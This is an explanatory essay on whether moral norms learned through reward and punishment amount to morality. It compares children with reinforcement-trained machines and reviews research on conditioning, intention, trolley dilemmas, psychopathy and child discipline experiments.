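# Are learned moral norms merely conditioned behaviour? Children, machines and the role of intention

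## The question and the terms it turns on

Moral learning is the process through which people come to know and keep the norms of their community, such as returning what belongs to someone else or keeping a promise. Psychologists study how children do this, while philosophers ask what must be true of the result for it to count as morality rather than just good training. Both questions now come up about machines, because some developers train artificial systems to behave acceptably by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. Parents also use reward and punishment, so anyone who suspects that a well-trained machine only behaves as if it were moral has to explain why the same suspicion does not apply to a well-brought-up child.

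A woman drops her purse on a station platform and walks on. In one version, Nora, who is six, runs after her and hands it back because adults have always praised Nora for returning things and she expects more praise. In another, Sam, also six, hands it back because the woman will need it to get home. In a third, a station robot returns it because its developers trained it with a system that scored such acts highly. The woman gets her purse back each time, and the three acts look much the same from across the platform.

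The comparison invites an argument:

1. Children acquire moral norms through reward and punishment.
2. Whatever a learner acquires through reward and punishment is only a trained disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances.
3. So a child's hold on moral norms is only a trained disposition.
4. Either a trained disposition is enough to make its owner a moral agent, or it is not.
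5. If it is not enough, children are not yet moral agents. If it is enough, a machine that went through similar training could be one.

Step 1 is overstated, since praise and punishment are only part of how children learn norms. The argument depends mostly on the word "only" in step 2. The word "yet" in step 5 is ambiguous. Every adult was once a child, and the steps include no account of what an adult adds to the trained disposition, so if the argument works against children, it may also work against adults.

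People usually reply that intention makes the difference. On this view, Sam means to help the woman, the robot means nothing, and no amount of scoring will change that. But Nora means to return the purse just as firmly as Sam does. If something important separates them, the word "intention" is not precise enough to identify it.

### Three things "merely conditioned" can mean

Someone who calls a good deed "merely conditioned" may be answering any of three questions.

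- How did the agent learn the norm? (Through reward and punishment, with no explanation or reflection.)
- What did the agent learn? (A link between a situation and a response, and nothing like a standard that covers other people and other cases.)
- What moves the agent now? (A cue, or the prospect of reward, and no concern for the norm or for anyone it protects.)

How someone learned a norm and what moves them to act on it are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. Suppose, in the purse example, that Sam's parents praised him for returning things as often as Nora's parents praised her. His learning was then as conditioned as hers, but on the platform he is still moved by the woman's trouble.

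A third child, Leo, was never praised for returning anything. His grandmother once used a lost glove to explain why people give things back, and he fully understood her. He can work out what to do with a phone, or a purse with no name in it. But he returns this purse because he has seen the woman reach for a banknote. He is acting for the reward, even though he learned a real rule by explanation.

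The clerk at the lost-property counter is a different case. She took the job because she felt for people who had lost things, but after thirty years she hands back a purse out of routine, before she has thought about anyone.

For the robot, only the question of how it learned has a ready answer. It may have acquired a response to purse-shaped objects on floors, and might well deliver the next purse to whoever is standing nearest. Or its training may have produced something that tracks who owns what. Its training history does not settle which of these it acquired, or whether anything "moves" it in the sense in which the woman's need moves Sam. Step 2 of the argument infers what a learner now has from how the learner learned, and the word "only" implicitly adds a claim about what moves the learner.

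### Conditioning and habit

*Conditioning* is learning in which behaviour changes because rewards or punishments have accompanied certain events or actions. Psychologists distinguish two kinds, and *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) uses both to explain why people help and share. In *Pavlovian*, or classical, *conditioning*, a learner comes to react to a signal because it has preceded something pleasant or unpleasant. If Nora has often been scolded while holding other people's things, the feel of an unfamiliar purse alone may make her draw back. On Gęsiarz and Crockett's account, the tendency to withdraw from what hurts is inborn, and conditioning attaches it to new signals. In *instrumental conditioning*, a learner comes to repeat or avoid an action because of what has followed it. For example, Nora gives things back because she was praised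 when she gave back a toy.

Learning theorists now think that instrumental conditioning can produce more than mindless routine. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, divides instrumental behaviour into goal-directed actions, which an animal or person performs because it remembers the goal and values it, and *habits*, which are heavily practised behaviours that a cue sets off automatically, without the goal in mind. The two differ in what happens when the reward loses its value. If Nora has fallen out with every adult on the platform and no longer wants their praise, she may now leave the purse where it is, in which case returning it was a goal-directed action, or she may still reach for it, in which case it was a habit.

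Nora, as first described, expects praise and wants it, so she is acting on a goal and a belief about how to reach it, not from habit. The clerk acts from habit, with no thought of reward. In everyday speech "conditioned" covers both, which is one reason arguments about it repeat themselves without being settled.

The robot's training resembles instrumental conditioning in outline. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe the standard set-up in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. At each step, the system is in some state (purse on the floor, owner walking away) and selects one of the available actions. A reward function assigns a positive or negative number based on the state, the action and the resulting state. By trial and error, a learning algorithm works towards a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected total reward. Ownership and need affect this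 process only to the extent that the developers' choice of states and rewards reflects them.

### Norms, and what it takes to follow one

A *norm* is a standard of how people ought to act, as distinct from a regularity in how they do act. In ordinary language, the word can mean either. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, give the example of its being "the norm" in some place to go to the bakery on Saturday mornings, which describes what people do there but doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Norms and regularities also support different expectations. If a finder pockets a purse, someone who merely predicted that finders return purses has made a bad prediction, while someone who holds the norm thinks the finder has done wrong and may say so.

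Schmidt and Rakoczy list four features of norms in this sense. A norm sets a *standard of correctness*, which keeping the purse violates even in a town where everybody keeps purses. It has *normative force*, meaning that it gives people a reason to act. Unlike a physical force, a norm can always be defied, and there would be no "ought" without that possibility. A norm also has *generality*, so it applies to any finder in Sam's position, whereas Sam's liking for trains binds nobody else. Finally, it *depends on context*. If an actress drops a purse as part of a play, the audience should not return it to her.

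These features let us distinguish two ways of doing the right thing. An agent acts *in accordance with* a norm by doing what the norm requires, for whatever reason. An agent *follows* a norm by doing what it requires because the norm, or the reason behind it, requires it. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of a toddler who happens to push a pawn one square forward. The move is legal, but the toddler is not yet playing by the rules. They add that we cannot tell the two apart by watching behaviour alone. Similarly, someone watching from across the platform could not tell that Nora, Leo and the robot only act in accordance with the norm of returning lost property, while Sam follows it. Sam follows the norm even if he never thinks of it as a rule, because he acts on the woman's need, which is the kind of reason the norm is based on.

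Psychologists disagree about whether conditioning could ever produce norm-following. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes positions ranging from theories that posit inborn mechanisms specialised for norms to theories that explain norms mostly by general-purpose processes, including classical conditioning and statistical learning. A theorist at the general-purpose end can hardly accept step 2 of the argument, because on that view people come to have norms through ordinary learning.

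*Internalization* means coming to hold a norm as one's own, so that one follows it without being watched or facing sanctions. According to the Stanford entry, if someone complies only to gain some benefit or meet other people's expectations, the compliance will disappear once the reward, punishment or expectation does. Finding a purse on an empty platform would therefore be a fair test of whether Nora has internalized the norm of returning it, but neither result would be conclusive. People can feel the pull of an internalized norm and still override it, like the entry's diner who believes in tipping but doesn't tip the waiter, so keeping the purse once wouldn't prove that she lacked the norm. Returning it could also be a matter of habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes habits as inflexible once formed, and the clerk would hand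 over the purse out of habit even on an empty platform.

### Intention, motive and intentionality

An *intention* is what an agent is trying to do or has settled on doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers describe three forms of intention, and Sam could show all three. If the woman has vanished into the crowd, he may intend to look for her tomorrow. He may pick up the purse with the intention of giving it back. When he gives it back, he does so intentionally. A child whose careless kick happened to send the purse to its owner's feet would have returned it without intending to.

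A *motive* is what moves an agent to act, such as concern for a person or hope of praise. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished motive from intention in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*. He was replying to a critic who had asked about a tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning so that he can torture him later. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive. What the tyrant wills to do is also different, because the rescue is the first step of a far worse act. On Mill's view, intention determines the morality of the act. Motive is the feeling that makes the agent will the act, and when it makes no difference to the act itself, it matters only to how we judge the person.

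Mill's distinction creates a problem for the usual reply in the platform case. Nora and Sam both intend the woman to get her purse back, so on Mill's view their acts are equally right. Intention can distinguish both children from the careless kicker, but distinguishing them from each other requires motive. Some philosophers want motive to count for more than Mill allowed. Knoks and Slavkovik describe one person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying and another who gives the same amount because it looks good. Drawing on recent work about what makes a response fitting, they count only the first donor as "getting things right".

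*Intentionality* is the philosophical term for a mental state's being about something. A belief about dinosaurs has it, and so do a fear of dogs and a hope of praise. The entry *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing it with intention, because intending is one particular state of mind with a special role in producing action, while beliefs, hopes, loves and intentions all have intentionality.

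The mix-up matters because a common case against machines rests on intentionality. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can undertake commitments, which in turn requires states that are about the world for the agent itself and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet holds that the same is true of the outputs of large language models, and concludes that such models are not fit subjects of praise or blame. This is a stronger claim than "the machine didn't mean to". It is also a separate objection from "merely conditioned", because it is based on how these models predict and sample words and would apply equally to a model that nobody had ever rewarded for anything.

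### Moral agents and moral patients

Definitions of *moral agent* differ in how much they require. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt one from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, on which a moral agent is anything capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. The robot easily meets this definition. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that some readers will find it too broad, and treat it as a stipulation useful to engineers who need to limit the harm their systems do. But it makes the second half of step 5 true almost by definition, and people who resist the argument have something more demanding in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. The argument is worth having about moral agency in this sense.

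Freire and colleagues distinguish moral agency from two related ideas. Moral competence is the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation and reach a suitable judgment, which a system might manage on paper without acting for any reason. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong or harm, or that otherwise warrants moral consideration. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

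People who accept the stricter definition can still disagree about when a child meets it. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, builds on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. He distinguishes a basic moral agency, which requires desires about other people's mental states, from a more flexible kind, in which a person uses moral reasons to guide and justify what they do. Nailer tentatively dates the basic kind to around 18 months and the flexible kind to no earlier than about three and a half years. He reports that Arpaly would wait until about the age when children correctly use the phrase "it's not fair". Nora and Sam are both old enough for either kind of agency by Nailer's estimates, so the "not yet" in step 5 could apply only to much younger children.

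## Learning by reward and punishment, and how much of morality it explains

The Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain argued in 1869 that conscience comes from punishment. Every society forbids certain actions and punishes the people who do them, so anyone who grows up in one comes to connect those actions with pain. In *Conscience Is Learned*, a selection from his book *Moral Science*, Bain says this fear of punishment turns into an aversion to the act itself, which "persists of its own accord" when the person no longer has any penalty in mind. He compared this to the way people who first want money for what it buys become attached to the money itself.

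Bain's best evidence concerns rules with no moral content. A gentleman of his day could feel more remorse for breaching the code of honour than for doing a real wrong, and people could feel as bound by customs about washing, dress and food as by the rule against lying. If punishment can make people feel remorse for breaking a dress code, it may be able to make them feel remorse for theft without an inborn sense of right and wrong. Bain did think that sympathy was inborn and strongly influenced conduct, but he didn't count it as the specifically moral part of conscience.

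Nearly a century later, the psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed Pavlovian conditioning as the mechanism. He held that a conscience is a collection of conditioned emotional responses. In *Classical conditioning, arousal, and crime*, Raine illustrates the theory with a small child who takes a cookie from the kitchen. A parent scolds the child, who feels upset. After several such episodes, the sight of a cookie, or even the thought of taking it, makes the child uneasy enough to leave it alone.

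If Eysenck was right, people who condition poorly should behave worse. Raine cites a 1978 review in which 12 of 14 studies found weaker conditioning in psychopaths, criminals or delinquents than in comparison groups. In Raine's own study of 101 schoolboys, with Peter Venables, antisocial boys from higher social classes conditioned poorly, but those from lower social classes conditioned well. Eysenck's theory allows for this, because he held that a child of thieves who conditions easily will learn to be a good thief. Raine concedes that social class is at best an indirect measure of how criminal a home is. Still, if Eysenck was right about the thieves' child, conditioning can attach a conscience to almost any code, whether it forbids theft or encourages it.

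### What a scolding does to a toddler

Learning theorists now often describe learning from reward and punishment with a short equation:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The value is a number the learner stores for an action, based on how the action has turned out so far. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far a single experience moves the value.

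Suppose a toddler pushes other children to get their toys, and her father scolds her every time. The value she assigns to pushing starts at 0, each scolding counts as a reward of −1, and her learning rate is 0.3.

- After the first scolding: 0 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0) = −0.30
- After the second: −0.30 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.30) = −0.51
- After the third: −0.51 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.51) = −0.66

The steps get smaller because each scolding surprises her less. The value eventually approaches −1, and she learns almost nothing from further scoldings.

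To get from values to behaviour, theorists commonly use a formula called softmax, which Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes as converting values into probabilities of acting. With two options it can take this form:

chance of pushing = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (value of pushing − value of asking)))

Here *b* measures how reliably the toddler picks the better option. If asking for the toy has a value of 0 and *b* is 3, three scoldings reduce the chance that she pushes from 50% to about 12%.

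Now suppose her father stops scolding, so that the reward for pushing is 0. The value rises from −0.66 to −0.46, −0.32 and −0.23 over the next three pushes. The equation predicts that her reluctance will fade, but only if she pushes. If the scoldings have put her off pushing altogether, she never finds out that her father has stopped, and the value stays at −0.66. So an aversion that lasts after the punishment ends may just show that the person never tried the act again, though Bain took it to be an independent conscience.

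It could also last because pushing still makes the other child cry. If the toddler finds the crying unpleasant, say −0.5, the value will settle at −0.5 even with no adult in the room. The equation works the same way whether the bad outcome is a penalty for the learner or somebody else's pain, so learning by reward and punishment doesn't have to be selfish.

Theorists add *temporal-difference learning* to explain how actions well before the scolding get a value. The value of the next action counts as part of the reward for the previous one. Once pushing has a negative value, walking up to another child to push her gets one too, even if nobody has ever scolded the toddler for walking. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, cites a good deal of evidence for prediction-error learning, much of it from dopamine-producing neurons in the midbrain.

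### Habit, foresight and the rat that has eaten enough

The toddler in this example is a *model-free* learner. She stores a value for an action based on how it was rewarded or punished in the past, but she doesn't represent why. A *model-based* learner chooses actions by using an internal model of the world to predict their outcomes. A model-based toddler knows that pushing leads to crying, that crying brings her father, and that he scolds. When he leaves for work, she can infer at once that nobody will scold her, whereas a model-free toddler would have to push several times to learn this.

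Experimenters distinguish the two with a test called *outcome devaluation*, which resembles the case where Nora no longer wants praise. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and return it to the lever. If it still presses, it is acting on the stored value of pressing, which being full has not changed. Rats stop or carry on depending on the conditions, and Ayars reports that they keep pressing after brain damage that stops the model-based system from guiding their behaviour.

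Rats that stop and rats that carry on were trained with the same food, so we can't tell from a rat's training history what it learned, and the same is true of the station robot. Being model-based doesn't make anyone moral, though, since Nora can use a model of the world to get praise just as well as Sam can use one to get the woman home.

### Why pushing seems worse than flipping a switch

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman used these two kinds of learning to explain a puzzle about moral judgment. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch, but about 90% think it is wrong to push the man, although both acts trade one life for five. Psychologists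 call sacrificing one to save five *utilitarian* and refusing to do so *deontological*.

On Cushman's theory, as Ayars sets it out, model-based learning favours saving the five in both cases because it compares outcomes. Model-free learning uses only the stored value of the action, whatever the outcomes in the story. That value is negative for pushing people, which has usually led to tears and punishment, but diverting trains has no such history. Some of our firmest moral prohibitions would then be stored negative values, like the toddler's −0.66.

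Cushman's evidence includes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2012. They asked people to perform pretend harms, such as smacking a baby doll on a table or pointing a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion. Performing the actions was also more aversive than watching them. This is hard to explain if people were only imagining the usual injuries, which they could do just as well while watching.

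In a second study, from 2014, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman asked people separately about harmless acts that look harmful, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about harmful outcomes, such as seeing a football player break a leg. People who disliked the acts more were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five, while dislike of the outcomes did not predict their judgments. The result fits Cushman's theory, but Ayars points out that caring a lot about rules against harm could lead people both to reject the sacrifice and to dislike miming a stabbing.

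Ayars also has a more general objection, that finding something aversive is different from thinking it wrong. I think this is the hardest objection for the theory to meet, or at least for the version in which aversion is the whole explanation. A man threatened by an armed robber in a café may dread cafés from then on, as the prediction-error rule implies, but he won't think that people who drink coffee in cafés are doing wrong. The participants who smacked the doll presumably didn't think they had done wrong either. In a 1952 passage quoted alongside Bain's text, the psychologist Solomon Asch made the similar point that we can expect society to punish us without believing that we have done anything wrong.

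Ayars suggests that people must also recognise that the act breaks a rule. In a 2009 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that people judged a sacrifice more harshly when it involved using one's own muscular force on the victim, but only if the harm was intentional. If the bad history of pushing were enough by itself, muscular force should have made people judge unintentional harm more harshly too.

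A second objection is that if moral judgments come from reward histories, people with different histories should judge differently, but they largely agree. Boys use physical force more than girls do and see more of it in games and on television, yet a study of 8,778 people found only a slight difference between the sexes on footbridge-style dilemmas. People of different cultures and levels of education also largely agree, and children condemn the push from the age of three. Greene and colleagues found that people object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, an act that can hardly have been punished often.

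The prediction-error rule partly answers this objection. With the toddler's numbers, the value of pushing is −0.97 after ten scoldings, and a hundred more would barely change it. Differences in how often people have encountered force might therefore have little effect. Differences in how bad the outcomes were should still matter, and Ayars asks for studies that compare people on this. Until someone runs them, the theory's most distinctive prediction has little support.

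### Harm as a means

Intention affects these judgments even when the movement is the same. Crockett compares two cases in which a bystander flips a switch. In one, the switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. In the other, it diverts the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing. He dies in both, but people judge the trapdoor case to be worse. His death is a means of saving the five in the trapdoor case and a foreseen side effect in the other.

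Cushman explains this by proposing that model-free values can attach to goals as well as to movements. The bystander has to adopt the subgoal "harm a person" to use the man as a means, and adopting that subgoal has usually led to distress and reprimands in the past, unlike adopting the subgoal "divert a train".

Ayars replies that this is the wrong comparison, because the bystander at the side track also knows that flipping the switch will kill someone. Cushman needs to show that harming people on purpose has led to worse outcomes in the past than harming them as a foreseen side effect, but the victim suffers in either case. Parents may punish deliberate harm more, but they also punish a child who grabs a toy from a shelf knowing that the other toys will fall and break. Alternatively, model-free learning might register only goals and ignore foreseen side effects. Ayars finds little evidence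 for this, and it would be a strange way to learn. Someone who has learned not to touch fire on purpose should also hesitate to reach into a fire for a dropped piece of food.

Crockett has a different explanation, which avoids most of this objection. When people think through a plan, they tend to stop following any line of thought that leads to something awful, so they give less weight to whatever comes after it. Suppose saving five lives is worth +5, a death is worth −1, and this "pruning" halves the weight of everything from the awful outcome onwards. On the side track, the death and the rescue are on separate branches, so the plan is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so the plan is worth only 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2.

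Both explanations assume that people already represent which outcomes are means and which are side effects. Reward and punishment might explain why we dislike using someone's death as a means, but they don't yet explain how we recognise that a plan does so.

### Learning to spare a stranger

Dilemmas test what people say about imaginary cases. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, studied people learning to prevent real pain. On each trial, a volunteer chose between two pictures. Each picture led to one coloured zone about 70% of the time and to a different zone about 30%. The volunteer made a second choice within the zone and saw whether it had led to an electric shock. In some blocks the shocks were for the volunteer and in others for a stranger. At the end, the experimenters delivered a tenth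 of the shocks.

The rare routes show which kind of learning a person is using:

| Route on the last trial | Result | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Shock | Switch | Switch |
| Common | No shock | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare | Shock | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare | No shock | Repeat | Switch |

A model-based learner who gets a shock after a rare route repeats the first choice, because that choice will probably lead to the other zone next time. A model-free learner just avoids whatever came before the shock.

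The 36 adults analysed used both kinds of learning. Their choices were more model-free when the shocks were for the stranger, but Lockwood and colleagues found no sign that they were less model-based. On a scale from 0 (wholly model-free) to 1 (wholly model-based), they averaged 0.55 for themselves and 0.45 for the stranger. The difference came from trials that ended in a shock. After those trials, volunteers were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves, so it is unlikely that they were simply paying less attention to the stranger.

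This is fairly good evidence that simple trial-and-error learning helps people avoid harming others, though the sample was small and the effect modest. It also shows that a stranger's pain can act as a punishment. But the participants were adults who had learned long before that hurting people is wrong, and in the laboratory they were learning which pictures led to shocks.

### Fear at three and crime at twenty-three

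*Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (Gao, Raine and colleagues, 2010) used data on 1,795 children in Mauritius whom researchers had tested at the age of three. The children heard two tones, one of which was often followed by a burst of unpleasant noise. Electrodes on their fingers measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. Twenty years later, the researchers searched court records and found that 137 of the children had since been convicted of a crime. They compared each offender with two people from the same cohort who had no conviction, matched for sex, ethnicity and social adversity.

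At age three, the 274 people in the comparison group responded more strongly to the warning tone than to the other tone, while the future offenders showed no such difference on average. The test came twenty years before the search of court records, so their crimes can't have caused their poor conditioning, and the matching makes poverty a less likely explanation.

Other causes remain possible. *Born to Be Criminal?* (Sterzer, 2010), an editorial on the study, names nutrition, parenting style and the mother's stress, none of which the researchers had systematically measured. Any of these might affect both a child's fear responses and later conduct. Sterzer also warns against using the test to predict what an individual will do. Gao agreed, telling ABC News that many poor conditioners never become criminals and that some criminals conditioned normally (*'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's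 Criminals*).

Even if poor conditioning contributes to crime, that doesn't show that conditioning produces morality. People who learn easily from warnings may keep the law because they have a conscience, as Eysenck thought, or because they are afraid of getting caught. They may also just be better at not getting caught, and court records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What psychopathy adds

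The psychologist James Blair proposed that a victim's distress acts as a punishment. Most children find other people's distress unpleasant, so they learn to avoid the actions that cause it. People with psychopathy, a condition that involves a lack of empathy and guilt, respond weakly to distress and so do not learn to avoid causing it. If Blair is right, they should have trouble with moral judgment as well as moral conduct.

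Blair's early results seemed to support this. He asked psychopaths about moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, and about conventions that a teacher could suspend, such as the rule against talking in class. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper, his small sample tended to treat both kinds as rules that no authority could suspend. But people in such studies may give the answers they think will look good. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* describes a later test of 109 imprisoned offenders that used a format designed to discourage this. Their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told the two kinds of rule apart, although some components of the scores did.

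The wider evidence is also weak. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Each correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

The emotional deficit is also open to doubt. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* found no difference between 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without it in how fearful faces affected their reaction times. Many studies have found weak fear responses in psychopathy, but *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* describes a rival explanation, that psychopathic people process threats poorly in the first place.

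Blair's theory still has defenders. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. It reports an effect of psychopathy on moral judgments when the questions separate emotional distress from physical harm. Another possibility is that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care enough to act on it, a view that Marshall and colleagues attribute to a 2010 study by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser. If so, conditioned aversion might matter more for following norms than for knowing them.

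### What conditioning does explain

Early critics doubted that conditioning could happen often enough in ordinary homes to produce a conscience. In *Two Psychologists look at 'Crime and Personality'*, a review of Eysenck's book, Sedgwick pointed out that laboratory conditioning works best when the two signals are a fraction of a second apart and seems to fail when the gap exceeds a few seconds. Parents rarely respond that quickly. He asked how such a delicate process could give nearly everyone in a culture similar norms.

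The limit is less strict than Sedgwick thought. In the Mauritius study, the noise began ten seconds after the warning tone did, and the comparison children still learned the connection. But the tone was still sounding when the noise began, so the study isn't much like the case of a father who hears at bedtime about an earlier push. Temporal-difference learning can link a chain of events to a later punishment. A parent can also make the link by telling the child what the scolding is for, but then the learning depends partly on the child's understanding.

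Another of Sedgwick's objections is harder to answer. Signing a cheque that will bounce takes the same movements as signing a good one, and a thief picks up a wallet in the same way as its owner does. Punishment can't give a child an aversion to theft in particular unless she can tell theft from picking up her own things. Cushman's theory allows values to attach to abstract descriptions such as "harm a person", but the child must still be able to apply the description. Punishment may prompt her to look for a difference between two similar acts, but the prediction-error rule doesn't explain how she finds it.

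Conditioning is much better at explaining why people feel bound by norms. It can explain why breaking a harmless custom may feel as bad as doing a real wrong, why people recoil from miming a stabbing, and why most of us don't weigh the pros and cons of theft every time we pass an unattended bag. Ayars suggests a combined view, in which a person condemns an act when they recognise that it breaks a rule and a conditioned aversion gives that recognition force.

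The aversion need not come from punishment. Crockett notes that parents tell children that hurting people is forbidden and warn them of the consequences. Crockett also notes that learners can use a model of the world to imagine an action and adjust its stored value accordingly. A toddler who understands why pushing hurts could, in principle, come to recoil from it automatically without ever being scolded.

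## What changes when discipline comes with reasons

A father who says "No pushing" can usually stop his toddler while he is in the room. It is harder to explain why she might hold back at the playground next week, when he isn't there. Grusec and Davidov's *Socializing Children* defines socialization as the ways people come to behave in line with their group's standards, beliefs, values and actions. Nora meets that definition when she returns the purse for praise. Internalization requires more, and since the 1960s psychologists have tried to find out which kinds of discipline produce it.

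### Forbidden toys and the timing of punishment

Early experiments treated learning a prohibition as a form of conditioning. In 1965 Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber worked with boys of about nine. An experimenter repeatedly set out two toys, one dull and one attractive, and asked the boy to pick one up and talk about it. The experimenter told some boys off as they reached for the attractive toy, and others only once they had picked it up. The experimenter then left each boy alone with another pair. The boys who had been told off earlier in the act were much more likely to leave the attractive toy untouched.

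Conditioning explains well why disapproval works better when it comes early. If someone stops a boy as he reaches for a forbidden toy, he comes to feel uneasy when he starts to reach, which is early enough to hold him back. If the disapproval comes late, he comes to feel uneasy when he is holding the toy, and by then he has already broken the rule. But parents rarely step in while the child is still reaching, as Sedgwick pointed out.

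Ross Parke's 1969 experiment suggests why a late scolding might still work. His subjects were boys in their first two years of school, and the punishment was an unpleasant noise. Parke varied how early the noise came, how loud it was, and what the boys were told. Some heard only that they shouldn't touch certain toys, while others heard that the toys might break and that the experimenter had no spares. A hidden observer then watched each boy alone with the toys.

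When the boys were given no reason, early and loud punishment worked better than late and soft punishment. Giving them a reason made timing and loudness matter much less, and they touched the toys less overall. A boy who knows that the toys might break can connect a late noise with what he did wrong. He can also work out what to do about a fragile toy that nobody has mentioned. Some developers train language models on reasons as well as approved answers, in the hope that the models will likewise be able to handle new cases.

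Parke's result can be read in two ways. The boy may care about the experimenter's toys, as Sam cares about the woman's journey home. Or the explanation may only help him predict what will annoy the experimenter, which is how Nora would use it. The observer was hidden, but a boy can still expect an adult to notice a broken toy. The test also came soon after the training, so it doesn't show how long the effect of the reason would have lasted.

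### Why a mild threat can work better than a severe one

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) studied how a threat affects a child's wish to break a rule. They tested 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, 11 girls and 11 boys, all about four years old. The experimenter showed each child five toys and ranked them by the child's preference, offering two at a time. He then put the second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it and left the room for ten minutes.

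In the mild condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. In the severe condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child "just a baby". Every child went through both conditions, on average 45 days apart, and half got the mild threat first. Nobody played with the forbidden toy under either threat, although one or two children touched it.

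The experimenter then ranked the toys again. Many children now liked the forbidden toy more, so Aronson and Carlsmith needed to know whether the severe threat had caused this. Several weeks later they used the procedure with half the children without any threat. The experimenter took the second-favourite toy with him when he left.

| Condition | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked the toy less |
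|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy removed (11 of them) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The severe threat and no threat gave nearly the same result. Something about the procedure made the toy more appealing, perhaps the attention it got or the children's boredom with the other four, and only the mild threat counteracted this. The prediction-error rule can't explain why the mild threat had a different effect, because no child disobeyed or was punished.

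Aronson and Carlsmith explained it by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together. A child who leaves an attractive toy alone because a man has threatened to take everything away has a strong reason for doing so. If the man would only be annoyed, the reason seems too weak to explain leaving the toy alone, and the child can ease the discomfort by deciding that the toy isn't so attractive.

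The effect may have lasted. Before the second session, about 45 days after the first threat, the experimenter ranked the children's toy preferences again. Of the 11 children who had first heard the mild threat, five ranked the toy lower and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had first heard the severe threat, two ranked it lower and three ranked it higher. Aronson and Carlsmith acknowledge that, with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

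Treating this as moral learning is also a problem, because the children who changed came to want the toy less. That makes a rule easier to keep, but it isn't the same as accepting it. If Leo decided that banknotes were boring, he might stop hoping for a reward, but he would be no more concerned about the woman.

Jonathan Freedman's experiment, *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), tested behaviour instead of liking. An experimenter told schoolboys in the second to fourth grades that it was wrong to play with a battery-powered robot. He told some of them that he would also be very angry and would have to do something about it. Hardly any boys played with the robot when left alone with it. Several weeks later, those who had resisted had another chance to play with it, with a different experimenter and no threat. Most of the boys who had been threatened with the experimenter's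 anger now played with the robot, compared with about a third of those told only that it was wrong.

Freedman also gave other boys either the mild or the severe threat but stayed in the room with them. The severity of the threat made little difference to what these boys did weeks later. So the mild wording was not enough by itself. The boys had to resist the robot when they could have played with it, without much outside pressure to explain their restraint.

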